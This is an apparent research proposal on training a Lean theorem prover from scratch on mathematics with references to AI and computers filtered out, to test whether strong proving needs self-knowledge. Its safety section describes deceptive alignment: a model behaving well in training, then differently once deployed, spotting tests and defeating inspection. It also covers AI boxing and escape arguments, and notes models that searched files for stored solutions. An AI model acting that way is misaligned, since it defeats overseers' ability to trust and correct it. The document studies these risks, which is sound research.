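# Training a theorem prover on text with AI and computers filtered out, as a test of whether strong proving needs self-knowledge

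## The proposal and the background it needs

In current AI research, a theorem prover is a model that writes mathematical proofs, which a computer program then checks. The proposed experiment asks whether such a model can become strong without learning what it is. Researchers would remove references to AI, computers and models like the prover from a large body of mathematical text, then train a prover from scratch on what remains. They would also train an unfiltered twin, with the same design and training compute, on the original text. Both would attempt the same theorems, and the researchers would test the filtered prover for signs that it had learned the missing facts anyway. If it keeps up with its twin and the tests find no such signs, then strong proving at that level does not need this knowledge. A failure to keep up would be less conclusive, because the deleted text may have taught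 useful mathematics as well as facts about AI.

### What a prover does

Most current provers write in Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof checker. Its users maintain a shared library of proved mathematics, Mathlib, to which Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, attribute more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs. A small theorem and its proof look like this:

```lean
theorem reverse_sum (x y z : ℝ) : x + y + z = z + (y + x) := by
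  rw [add_comm x y]
  rw [add_comm (y + x) z]
```

The first line states the theorem that the two sums are equal for any real numbers x, y and z. In Lean, the left side means (x + y) + z. Each of the next two lines is a tactic, an instruction that changes what remains to be proved, and `rw` is short for "rewrite". `add_comm` is the library fact that the order of two numbers in a sum makes no difference, so the first tactic turns the left side into (y + x) + z. The second tactic treats y + x as a single number and swaps it with z, which gives z + (y + x). Both sides now match, so the proof is complete.

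A prover has to find lines of this kind. Some provers write a whole proof before submitting it to Lean. NanoProof, a small open prover built by Kripner and Straka, works one tactic at a time. It samples six candidate tactics for the current goal, runs them in Lean, discards those that fail and continues searching from the rest. The proofs it finds can be clumsy. During training it proved that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) in 30 tactics, many of which moved terms back and forth, and a pruning routine then cut the proof to three tactics.

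Lean can check a proof without anyone having to judge whether the prover understood what it was doing. Tactics are complicated programs that may contain bugs, so Lean translates their output into a minimal internal language and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks the finished proof against fixed rules. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel is kept small and separate so that anyone can verify a proof without trusting the code that produced it.

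A proof can also be checked without trusting its author. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with deliberately malicious ones, and describes a way to validate them. A tool named comparator starts from a trusted copy of the theorem's statement and confirms that the submission proves exactly that statement. It builds the submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps malicious code from reaching the rest of the machine, and can check the proof with several independently written kernels. This still requires that the logic is sound, the sandbox holds, and the kernels don't all share a bug. A person also has to read the statement carefully, because Lean can't check that it expresses what the mathematician meant. The experiment's main measurement is therefore unusually clean, because every model is scored by the number of its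 proofs that the kernel accepts.

### How a prover learns

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches the model to predict each token (a word or fragment of a word) in a large corpus from the tokens before it. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct next tokens slightly more likely. Most of a language model's factual knowledge comes from this stage, including any knowledge of AI.

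Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as proof steps written by people. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This method suits a prover well because Lean can do the scoring. Researchers call all training after pretraining "post-training".

NanoProof went through all of these stages at a scale a university group could afford. Kripner and Straka trained a one-billion-parameter network on 10 billion tokens of mathematical and code-related text, then fine-tuned it on about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. For reinforcement learning, they used about 97,000 problems that had been automatically translated into Lean statements, a process known as autoformalization. The first two stages took 16.3 hours on four graphics processors, and the reinforcement learning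 took another 45 hours on a larger machine. With 16 attempts per problem, the finished prover solved 50.8% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad and undergraduate mathematics.

That is far below the strongest provers. Kripner and Straka cite 99.6% on the same test for Seed-Prover, which is built on a large language model, and their own prover, NanoProof, cannot solve problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. NanoProof is relevant to the proposed experiment because it was trained from scratch. Many stronger provers start from a general model that someone else pretrained. BFS-Prover, for instance, starts from a version of Qwen2.5, whose developers have not disclosed its pretraining corpus. Filtering the later stages of such a prover's training would not remove what the base model had already learned about computers and AI. The filtered prover therefore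 has to be trained from scratch, and NanoProof is evidence that this can produce a working prover. However, Kripner and Straka did not filter out computers or AI, and their pretraining text included material about code.

### Knowing what one is, and tracking how one is doing

The word "self-knowledge" covers two abilities that the experiment has to distinguish. One is descriptive self-knowledge, which means knowing facts about what one is, such as being a neural network trained by a company. For example, a prover that reasons in words before it writes Lean might note that language models often cite lemmas that do not exist, and so search Mathlib for a lemma's name before using it. It would be applying a fact about language models to itself, and it most likely learned that fact from text.

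Functional self-monitoring means tracking one's own progress, confidence or remaining budget, with or without a concept of what one is. In NanoProof, for example, the network suggests tactics and also estimates how deep the rest of the proof will be. It spreads probability over the numbers from 1 to 64 and takes the average, and the search uses this estimate to decide which branch to pursue. The network learns to make the estimate from training data in which every proof step is labelled with its distance from the end of the proof. During reinforcement learning, the prover's own successful proofs supply further examples, so the estimate comes to reflect what this particular prover can do. The network does not need to represent that it is a network to do any of this.

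Filtering out text about AI would not remove that second ability. A prover trained on the filtered text could still estimate that a branch was hopeless and abandon it, and this would not be evidence that the filter had failed. The comparison tests only whether strong proving needs descriptive self-knowledge.

### Why the missing knowledge matters for safety

One long-standing worry in AI safety is that a model will behave well during training because it has worked out that it is in training, then behave differently once people rely on it. To do this, the model has to know that it is an AI model, that training changes models according to what they do, and roughly how. It also has to expect a later deployment in which people will constrain it less, and to know what its overseers reward.

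A model would need to know more to deceive people who are looking for deception. It would have to know that its aims differ from theirs and that they would probably switch it off if they found out. It would also need some way to tell a test from real use. If they inspect its internal activity, it would have to know that such inspection exists and have some idea of how to defeat it.

People have written publicly about all of these things, so a model can learn about them from general text. A solver that has never encountered the idea of a trained program has less information for reasoning about its training, overseers or deployment. This is the safety case for the experiment, and it depends on the solver being useful without that knowledge. If strong proving turned out to need the removed knowledge, developers would have to give up either strong proving or the safety benefit of the filtering.

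Ignorance of AI can only hinder misbehaviour that depends on reasoning about the situation, so a filtered prover would need a sound checker as much as any other prover. For example, the interface that ran NanoProof's tactics did not originally pass each step to Lean's kernel. By trying many tactics, the search found 12 invalid proofs on MiniF2F's validation problems that the interface accepted as correct. Lean itself rejects the one that Kripner and Straka print. The model has one billion parameters and writes tactics of at most 24 tokens, so it presumably had no idea that it was exploiting anything.

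### Where the idea comes from

The closest earlier proposal is "STEM AI", one of the designs compared in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). Its developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a model's internal computation) to make sure that the computation dealt with nothing else. The hope is that the model would lack detailed knowledge of human behaviour and so be much less able to trick people. Hubinger also suggests that modelling an agent such as a human may make a system more inclined to become an agent itself, so a model that never does this should be easier to keep from pursuing its own goals.

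Hubinger acknowledges several weaknesses in the plan. He thinks that the best possible STEM solver would probably still acquire goals that set it against people, and that the plan works only if inspection and the lack of human models prevent this in practice. Restricting the subject matter still leaves a risk, because a model that thinks only about mathematics could construct another model that thinks about something else. STEM AI also cannot help make other AI systems safe, since its own safety rests on never considering humans or AI. Its discoveries might make advanced AI easier to build without making it any safer.

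The proposed experiment also restricts the training data, but Hubinger wanted to keep STEM AI from modeling people, whereas this experiment filters out text about AI and computers. The filtered mathematical corpus would still contain many references to people, from the surnames attached to theorems to the shoppers and train passengers in school exercises, so the prover would be exposed to more information about people than STEM AI would.

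A more selective proposal for general-purpose models appeared in 2023. It keeps the ordinary training corpus and removes only documents that could teach a model about its own workings or about how people detect misaligned models. The crude version drops the main online forums on AI alignment and the machine-learning papers on the preprint server arXiv, which by one rough guess would remove about 80% of the relevant material. The proposal's author argued that developers who want AI assistants for alignment research can train a model without that literature, screen it for safety, and fine-tune it on the literature only if it passes. If machine-learning papers turn out to improve general reasoning, as code seems to, the author thought developers should accept the loss. The author expected no substantial loss from dropping the forums alone, because they hold so little text compared with a whole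 training corpus, but did not say the same of the papers. The author had a weaker answer to the objection that a very capable model could infer the missing facts, which was that perhaps it could, but nobody knows, and filtering takes little effort. These were judgements about drawbacks that no one had measured at the time, and the proposed experiment would measure one of them for mathematics.

People on the same forums had already disagreed about whether anyone can keep a mathematical model's data clean. The optimists wanted something modest, a proof assistant slightly better than the best humans. They argued that pure mathematics contains too few clues about the physical world for even a very clever system to work out that it runs on a machine with operators. A sceptic replied that software on a real computer may not need to know much about the world to break out of its program, since nobody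 can reliably secure computers even against people. The sceptic added that mathematicians want to understand proofs, which takes far more communication with the system than yes-or-no answers. Even the optimists conceded that adding programming to the training data would make the task harder, because developers would have to strip the code of variable names and other details that hint at the outside world.

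The post *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* gives the strictest standard for clean data, which it credits to a researcher who writes as davidad. It requires developers to supply only inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds built the AI and atoms obeyed different physics. Self-play in the board game Go meets this standard because the rules are the only input. Commenters objected that science problems do not, since the choice of problems and the way people phrase them reveal something about human technology and psychology. This objection is plainly right for mathematical prose, and no filter that leaves readable mathematics could meet davidad's standard. The proposed experiment can only pursue a weaker goal, a prover without usable knowledge of AI and computers.

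A prover can come close to meeting the strict standard if its developers give it no human mathematics. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), an agent trained only on problems that it set itself, starting each proof from the axioms. It steadily improved at proving human-written theorems from a logic textbook and from a game that teaches beginners to use Lean. Only the final version could prove the general rule that succ(n) + m = succ(n + m), where succ(n) is the number after n. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) goes further, with an agent that starts from a formal system's primitive rules and builds a library of its own discoveries. Such agents have no text from which to learn what they are. But the 2024 agent's successes are very elementary, so the proposed experiment keeps human mathematics in the training data and takes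 on the harder job of cleaning it.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the whole experiment, but parts of it have been done. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical ability from language models by filtering their pretraining text, with little effect on other abilities. The closest match is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which flagged 9.30% of its pretraining data as possible discussion of AI, replaced it with other text, and found that the resulting models did about as well as the study's other models on general capability benchmarks. However, it used general language models and studied how text about AI affects a model's alignment, not whether a prover can do without that text.

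## How self-knowledge might help a prover, and what counts as competitive

The claim that strong proving needs self-knowledge is too vague to test as it stands. It could mean that descriptive self-knowledge is necessary, so that every prover above some level of ability knows roughly what it is. A single prover that reached that level without this knowledge would refute the claim for that level and every lower one, but not for higher ones. It could also mean that descriptive self-knowledge is merely useful, so that a prover with it proves more theorems, or proves them with less compute, than an otherwise identical prover without it. Testing this second claim requires comparing two such provers, because a strong prover without self-knowledge might have been even stronger with it.

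Another possibility is that only functional self-monitoring matters, meaning that a prover needs a running estimate of how its work is going but gains nothing from facts about what it is. Filtering out text about AI would then not in itself weaken the prover, but removing the running estimate would. The estimate can come from outside the model. Most of the strongest provers run inside a harness, a program that gives a model its tools, keeps its notes and calls it again when it stops, and a harness can do some of the monitoring.

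### The case that a prover needs to know what it is

The strongest current systems can work on one theorem for days. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) puts general-purpose language models into a simple harness of the same name. The model edits a Lean file, and Lean checks it after every edit. When the model submits the file or runs out of turns, a separate validator tests the result. If the validator rejects it, another language model call summarizes the attempt, and the prover continues from that summary. Successful attempts took as many as 1,123 summaries and as long as 95 hours of active work, and produced proofs as long as 7,124 lines.

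Over that span, a prover has to judge whether to continue with a failing approach, whether a lemma name it comes up with is real, and how far to trust its own notes. These judgments depend on facts about itself, and the instructions that Moalla and colleagues wrote for h1 show how specific those facts can be. They warn the prover that an unknown Mathlib name is usually a wrong or renamed lemma, and that it won't find a finished proof by guessing a name. They also require summaries to present the prover's conclusions as its beliefs, because otherwise it would treat an old mistake as settled fact and never revisit it. A model that had already learned about these failures from text about language models might not need the instructions.

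Self-knowledge might also help a prover that works in a team of models. Moalla and colleagues mention OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, in which about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. If a prover knew that its teammates were copies of itself, it could infer that their agreement on a plan was weak evidence for the plan, since copies tend to make the same mistakes. Lean couldn't show whether the plan was promising, because it only checks proofs.

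A prover may also need more judgement as people design less of the process. Developers currently choose whether to spend a budget on one long attempt or several shorter ones. On five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, extending a single h1 attempt succeeded more often and cost less than making three attempts with a similar harness. But Moalla and colleagues found that repeated attempts did better at larger budgets, and concluded that the right balance is hard to set in advance. They suggest leaving the choice to the model, which would then have to judge its own prospects.

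The strongest provers are now mostly general models, which have read a great deal about AI. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no special training in proof, a framework for breaking theorems into lemmas. It solved 70% of a new set of 60 olympiad-style problems, while specialised prover models solved 5%. This is poor evidence that strong proving needs self-knowledge, because general models also differ from specialised ones in size and breadth of training. Gemini solved under 10% of the problems without the framework, so most of the improvement came from the framework.

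In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, put good theorem proving "a hair's breadth away from full AGI", meaning AI with general human-level intelligence. If he is right, that would support the view that strong proving needs self-knowledge, and a prover strong enough to be interesting might work out what it is, whatever its developers removed from its training text. But Soares was talking about general intelligence, and a general reasoner would not necessarily use facts about itself to prove theorems.

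### The case that a learned number is enough

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, appears to manage its effort without needing a concept of itself. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of three billion parameters that takes the current state of a Lean proof and produces a list of tactics to try and a single number estimating how much work remains. During training, each tactic subtracts one point, so a state that needs T more tactics has a value of −T. If a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proof, the value is based on the part with the longest remaining proof. For example, if the parts need three and five more tactics, the value before the split is −1 + min(−3, −5) = −6. The search concentrates on the branches that look most promising.

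NanoProof estimates remaining depth in much the same way. In both systems, the network receives only the proof's hypotheses and goals, with no description of itself. AlphaProof still proved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest problem of the competition. Its pretraining text contained about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, so AlphaProof may well have learned facts about computers and AI. Its results therefore show that a prover can allocate its effort through a procedure in which such facts have no obvious role, but not that a prover without those facts can reach this level.

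The estimate can also come from outside the prover. *LeanProgress* (2025) trained a separate model to predict how many steps a proof still needed, from the current state and optionally the steps so far. Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, used something far simpler, a logistic regression, which is a basic statistical formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Their system first breaks a theorem into lemmas, then makes repeated attempts at each part. After at least two failures, the regression estimates the chance that another attempt will succeed. It uses the number of attempts so far, how similar the failed proofs are and how varied Lean's error messages are. The system then calculates

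value of another attempt = chance of success − λ × expected cost

where λ sets how much the user cares about cost. If the result is positive, the system tries again, and otherwise it abandons the current breakdown. For instance, with a 6% chance of success and a weighted cost of 0.08, the value is −0.02 and the system stops. On 85 competition problems, this rule cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by 28.9% on average, compared with giving every problem a fixed number of attempts. The regression is a model of one prover's habits of failure, which makes it a form of self-monitoring for the system as a whole, yet it contains no concept of a prover. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues tested it with a small prover, however, and it chose only between continuing and stopping. Long proofs require many other judgements.

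Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, considered a machine of roughly this design in a 2021 debate with the researcher Richard Ngo. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes him as saying that human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove smaller results on the way to larger ones. A network that had only memorised patterns would need an outer search to give it direction, like the one in the game-playing system AlphaZero. Yudkowsky thought this search might be powerful enough "without being reflective", so superhuman formal proving might be much easier to build without also building an agent. He immediately added that the answer might turn out to be "lolnope". He also warned that people prove theorems with reasoning they also use to make tools and deal with one another, so skill at proving might generalise to manipulating people.

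AlphaProof, which uses an AlphaZero-style search guided by a network, is close to what Yudkowsky described. Combined with AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, it reached a silver medallist's score at the 2024 olympiad, which falls short of superhuman proving. h1 has since settled eight problems that a public collection listed as open, but it used GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model whose developers did not filter AI out of its training data. Yudkowsky's conjecture about superhuman provers therefore remains untested. It also concerns reflection, which is broader than descriptive self-knowledge. A prover could reason about its own reasoning without knowing that it was a neural network.

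### What happens when models manage their own effort

Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a benchmark of formal proofs, also tests whether a model can submit its work before it runs out of turns. Each model has 40 turns per problem to search Mathlib, test Lean code and submit one proof. The harness shows a turn counter, gives increasingly urgent warnings starting ten turns before the end, and offers only the submission tool on the final turn. Many models still fail to submit reliably. DeepSeek V4 scored 16%, although nearly every proof it submitted was correct. Inkling rarely submitted anything and scored zero. Vals AI describes both models as unable to stop working rather than unable to do mathematics.

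That may be too generous. A model can check its draft in Lean before submitting it, so a model that submits only proofs Lean accepts will be right almost every time, however few problems it can solve. DeepSeek V4 may never have found a proof in some of the missing cases. Vals AI could check this by counting the runs in which Lean accepted a complete proof but the model didn't submit it.

A lack of facts about AI is unlikely to explain either case, because these are general language models whose training text presumably included plenty about AI, and the harness showed them exactly how many turns remained. Vals AI also found models making long series of searches for theorems that do not exist. Language models' tendency to invent references is widely discussed, so these models had very probably been trained on text about it, yet they still invented theorems. Descriptive self-knowledge is clearly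 not sufficient for good self-management, though it might still help a model that could apply it.

Models can also stop too early, and a harness can prevent this. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 of 100 advanced algebra problems in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. With h1's instructions and Lean tools added, it solved 73, and in h1 itself it solved 83. Moalla and colleagues attribute part of the remaining difference to persistence. In Claude Code, the model could stop without submitting its proof to the validator, or after the validator rejected it, whereas h1 started another round. With the summaries between rounds, the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 598 of 672 competition problems, compared with 554 without them.

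Some of h1's instructions suggest that descriptive knowledge about oneself and one's surroundings can hurt proving as well as help it. They tell the model that it is a "world-class research mathematician" and that it should ignore whether a problem is open. They also forbid the summaries to repeat a claim that a proof is infeasible in one session, because the prover would believe it and stop. Another instruction addresses models that used their access to Lean to search the machine's files for a stored solution. A prover that had never heard of files would be less likely to waste time this way, and one that had never read about the limits of language models might give up less often. On six open Erdős problems, one attempt with the detailed instructions outperformed six attempts with one-line prompts. But the detailed instructions also explained the tools and the rules, so the advice about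 giving up may explain little of the gain.

Research on whether models can predict their own success supports the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of solving 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though Anthropic's Claude models did improve.

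Barkan and colleagues then offered models a series of nine paid contracts, in which a model gained a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. They chose the contracts so that a model could complete about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its record to accept only about half, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 barely changed and roughly broke even. Sonnet had become more cautious without getting better at telling which contracts it could complete. On longer software tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may do better, but these results count against the idea that general knowledge about AI produces sound self-assessment.

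How researchers phrase the question also seems to matter. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared the accuracy of 12 models with separate success estimates based on their assessments of effort, ability and confidence. On hard tasks, the ability-based estimates were too high for every model, by 17 to 60 percentage points. The effort-based estimates were closer on average for 11 models and tied for the other. An assessment of effort is arguably more about the task than about the model, much like AlphaProof's estimate of how many tactics remain. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so a smaller gap does not prove that the effort-based estimates were better for individual tasks.

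Developers can also train a model to predict its own success before it answers, as in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026). According to that study, the training may change the ability the model is supposed to assess. Like NanoProof's depth estimate, this training needs no text that explains what the model is.

The evidence makes it seem doubtful that a prover needs self-knowledge, at least to reach AlphaProof's strength, and strongly supports the view that monitoring helps. The studies don't show whether descriptive self-knowledge is useful, because none of them removed it from a model and measured the effect.

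### What counts as competitive

A filtered prover could be competitive with its unfiltered twin or with the world's best provers. Being competitive with the twin means solving nearly as many theorems under the same conditions. Before seeing any results, the researchers choose how many fewer the filtered prover can solve and still count as competitive.

The usual measure, pass@k, counts the problems that a prover solves at least once in k attempts, but what counts as an attempt varies widely between systems. Moalla and colleagues point out that a single attempt allows 16 revisions of the proof plan in one system and 50 rounds of work in another. The harness matters just as much. With the same Gemini model and a limit of $20 per problem, one simple harness solved 18 of 100 competition problems and h1 solved 69. Both twins should therefore run in the same harness with the same computation budget.

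The problems also have to be of suitable difficulty, because the test can't reveal a difference between the twins if both solve almost everything or almost nothing. A saturated benchmark, meaning one where the best systems solve nearly all the problems, may still suit a weaker prover. MiniF2F no longer separates the leading systems, but NanoProof solves only about half of MiniF2F's test problems, so the benchmark could still separate two provers of NanoProof's size.

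Being near the frontier is a much harder standard, and it has to be tied to a date. The results below had appeared by the end of October 2026. The h1 results come from a single run per problem.

| Benchmark | Contents | Leading result | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | 488 olympiad and undergraduate problems | Seed-Prover, 99.6% of the test problems | Yes |
| PutnamBench | 672 problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition | h1 with GPT-5.5, 670; Aleph Prover, all 672 | Yes |
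| ProofBench | 100 private problems from advanced undergraduate and graduate mathematics | Four entrants, 100% | Yes |
| FATE-X | 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol, 90 | No |
| FC100-solved | 100 research conjectures that mathematicians have already settled | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol, 78 | No |
| FormalQualBench | 23 theorems at or above PhD qualifying-exam level | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol, 14 | No |

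PutnamBench now mainly measures how cheaply a system can solve its problems. h1 also solved all 672 after extra attempts on the last two. ProofBench also leaves little room for improvement. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Aleph Prover, a specialised system from Logical Intelligence, all scored 100%, and four more models scored 99%. Aleph Prover scored 99% with a limit of $75 per problem, and the one remaining proof cost $113.

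ProofBench also has a slightly looser standard of proof than h1's validator. It accepts the Lean command `native_decide`, which relies on compiled code as well as the kernel, while the validator rejects any proof that depends on it. This difference changed the scores of only seven models, by one problem each, but a comparison of the twins should follow the stricter rule if it is to rely on the kernel alone to check proofs.

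The more informative standard is therefore about 90 out of 100 problems on FATE-X and about 78 out of 100 on FC100-solved. FC100-solved is a random sample from Formal Conjectures, a collection of research conjectures that people have written in Lean. The sampled problems have known solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and a general model may have read some of those solutions. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure how much this helped. The experimenters could remove the benchmark solutions from both twins' training text, but the frontier scores might then be somewhat too high a standard.

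AlphaProof's score of 50 on FC100-solved is an intermediate target for a specialised prover. h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78 of the same problems, and with DeepSeek V4 Flash it matched AlphaProof's 50 at an estimated cost limit below $0.30 per problem. Even the intermediate target would be expensive to reach from scratch, since AlphaProof's main reinforcement-learning phase took roughly 80,000 chip-days on Google's AI chips, equivalent to 20 days on 4,000 of them. NanoProof used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's total training compute. A university group could realistically compare twins of NanoProof's size, but even if the twins performed equally well, that wouldn't show whether frontier provers need self-knowledge.

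## References to computers and AI in mathematical text

To build the filtered corpus, researchers have to decide what counts as a reference to AI or computers. A sentence about ChatGPT clearly does. A theorem about Turing machines is harder to classify, because these are abstract mathematical objects that Alan Turing defined in 1936, before general-purpose electronic computers existed. Lean is software, but the prover has to write in it. No single boundary suits all these cases, so the experiment uses four filter tiers. Each tier in the table removes everything the tiers above it remove, plus one more kind of text.

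| Filter tier | What it adds to the removal | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI, machine learning and language models | "We asked ChatGPT for a proof"; a chapter on training neural networks |
| Software | Computers, software and code | "We computed the table in SageMath"; a Python script |
| Theory of computation | Turing machines, recursion theory, complexity theory and algorithms | The halting problem; a bound on the running time of a sorting method |
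| Lean | The proof checker, its tactics and the comments in Mathlib | A tactic manual; a note on why a proof compiles slowly |

Filtering out even the AI tier removes some mathematics. By a well-known theorem, neural networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as one likes. An analyst could state the same result without mentioning neural networks, using sums of the form a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ), where σ is continuous and not a polynomial. Rewriting the first version as the second would keep the theorem, which deletion would lose.

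In other cases, AI is only part of a result's history. *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer* (Buzzard, 2024) describes a neural network that learned to predict a knot's signature, a whole number, from geometric measurements of the knot. Researchers worked out which measurements mattered most to the prediction, and mathematicians then proved a theorem relating the signature to the knot's volume and two other quantities. The AI tier would remove this story but could keep the theorem and its proof.

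Computers played a similar part in the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which concerns the rational solutions of certain cubic equations. Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used EDSAC II, a Cambridge computer, to count solutions modulo small primes overnight. The software tier could keep the conjecture, since its statement doesn't refer to computers. The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Buzzard notes that every known proof relies on a computer, so the software tier would keep the theorem but remove all its proofs.

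The theory-of-computation tier includes results from fields that seem to have little to do with computers, such as number theory. One such result is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. Researchers would also need to define "algorithm", since long division and Euclid's method for finding a greatest common divisor are both algorithms. A workable rule would remove discussion of algorithms, including their running times and limits, and keep step-by-step methods that a text merely uses.

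Lean proofs are code, so the software tier must explicitly exempt them. Otherwise it would remove the examples from which the prover learns to write proofs.

### Sentences that refer to themselves

Some mathematical statements refer to themselves, and a careless filter might remove them as a form of self-knowledge. The best-known example comes from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Logicians give every formula a code number, which turns claims about formulas into claims about numbers. Gödel's sentence then takes three steps:

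1. Take the formula with code n and put the number n in place of its variable. Let sub(n) be the code of the resulting sentence.
2. Fix a list of axioms for arithmetic. Let A(x) be the formula "the sentence with code sub(x) has no proof from these axioms", and let a be the code of A(x).
3. Put a in place of x. The result, A(a), is true exactly when the sentence with code sub(a) has no proof. But that sentence is A(a) itself.

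So A(a) is true exactly when the axioms do not prove it. If the axioms prove only true statements, then A(a) is true but they cannot prove it.

Gödel's sentence concerns an axiom system and a number. It contains no information about who or what is reading it, just as "This sentence has five words" is true whoever reads it. A reader would need a further premise to learn something about itself from Gödel's sentence, such as that its own reasoning follows those axioms.

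Some writers add such a premise. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that human minds are not machines. AI safety researchers have used Löb's theorem to study whether an AI agent could trust a successor that reasons as it does. Löb's theorem itself is about proof. If the axioms prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", they already prove P. The AI tier should remove the discussions of minds and agents and keep both theorems.

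Fixed points are even less of a concern. A fixed point of a function f is a value x with f(x) = x, such as 0 or 1 for the squaring function, and most theorems about fixed points involve no sentence that refers to itself. Programs that print themselves look more suspicious, but the trick works in plain English:

> Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

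Anyone who follows this instruction reproduces it exactly but learns nothing about themselves. A self-printing program belongs in the software tier because it is code, and the general theorem behind it, Kleene's recursion theorem, in the theory-of-computation tier because it concerns computable functions.

Deleting text just because it involves self-reference would badly damage the training text's coverage of logic without making the prover any more ignorant of what it is. It would remove the theorems of Gödel and Löb, along with Alfred Tarski's proof that truth in arithmetic cannot be defined within arithmetic. It would also remove a standard way of showing that one system of axioms is stronger than another, which relies on Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

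### Words with more than one meaning

The simplest filter deletes every passage that contains a listed word, but the obvious words to list all have other uses in mathematics.

| Word | What the filter is looking for | A use it should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model | A structure that satisfies some axioms, as the integers under addition satisfy the axioms for a group |
| Machine | A computer | An "infinite loop space machine", a general method in topology for building certain spaces |
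| Network | A neural network | A graph whose edges have capacities, such as pipes that carry water |
| Oracle | An imaginary aid that answers questions no algorithm can | In optimisation, a source that supplies a function's value or slope at a chosen point |
| Kernel | The core of Lean or of an operating system | The elements that a structure-preserving map sends to the identity |
| Program | Software | A linear program, which asks for the largest value of a linear quantity under linear constraints |
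| Agent | An AI agent | A person or firm that makes choices in an economic theorem |

The word "computer" has also changed meaning. In the early 1600s John Napier, who constructed the first tables of logarithms, wrote of scholars with "plenty of pupils and computers". As Buzzard explains, a computer was then a person who calculated. Product names are ambiguous too. Lean is a theorem prover, but ladders in school exercises lean against walls, and the mathematician Claude Chevalley shares a name with Anthropic's models.

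A passage can also reveal that a computer was used without containing any of these words. For example, "The remaining cases took nine hours" suggests a computer to anyone who knows how such proofs work.

Subject labels have similar problems. Authors choose the categories for their arXiv papers, and arXiv's definition of the AI category, as reproduced by rOpenSci, includes theorem proving. Dropping every paper in that category would therefore remove material reserved for the Lean tier.

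### Traces in ordinary papers

Many references to computing are incidental. A paper about groups may include the words "we verified the remaining cases by computer", and its reference list may name the software. Footnotes link to code, and acknowledgements name computing centres. The raw files are also hard to filter, because mathematicians usually write papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language with its own commands and packages.

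Software citations give a lower bound on how often mathematical papers refer to computers. *swMATH* (Chrapary, Dalitz et al.) describes a catalogue that tracks these citations in zbMATH Open, a database of about 4.3 million mathematical publications. By September 2021 it had found 475,011 references to software in 244,084 entries, or about 5.7% of the database. The share is probably higher among recent papers, since many entries predate modern software. The catalogue relies heavily on titles, keywords and reference lists, so it can miss software that authors mention only in the text.

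Studies based on reading the papers themselves tend to find more mentions of software. *Software Citation in Theory and Practice* (2018) cites one in which 80% of 90 randomly selected biology papers mentioned software, and suggests a similar study of mathematics papers. Biologists handle more data than most mathematicians, so we cannot assume the figure holds for mathematics. An analysis cited in *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) found that one in five arXiv papers linked to the code-hosting site GitHub by 2021, but that figure covers all fields, not just mathematics.

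Judging by labels, mathematics and computer science overlap modestly on arXiv. In *RealMath* (2025), a benchmark that draws on research papers, 3.16% of a mathematics sample from mid-2022 carried the machine-learning label and 4.51% carried computer science's discrete-mathematics label, though some papers may have had both. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) found that three of the first 100 papers in arXiv's mathematics list for March 2026 had computer science as their main category, but that sample is too small to give a reliable share.

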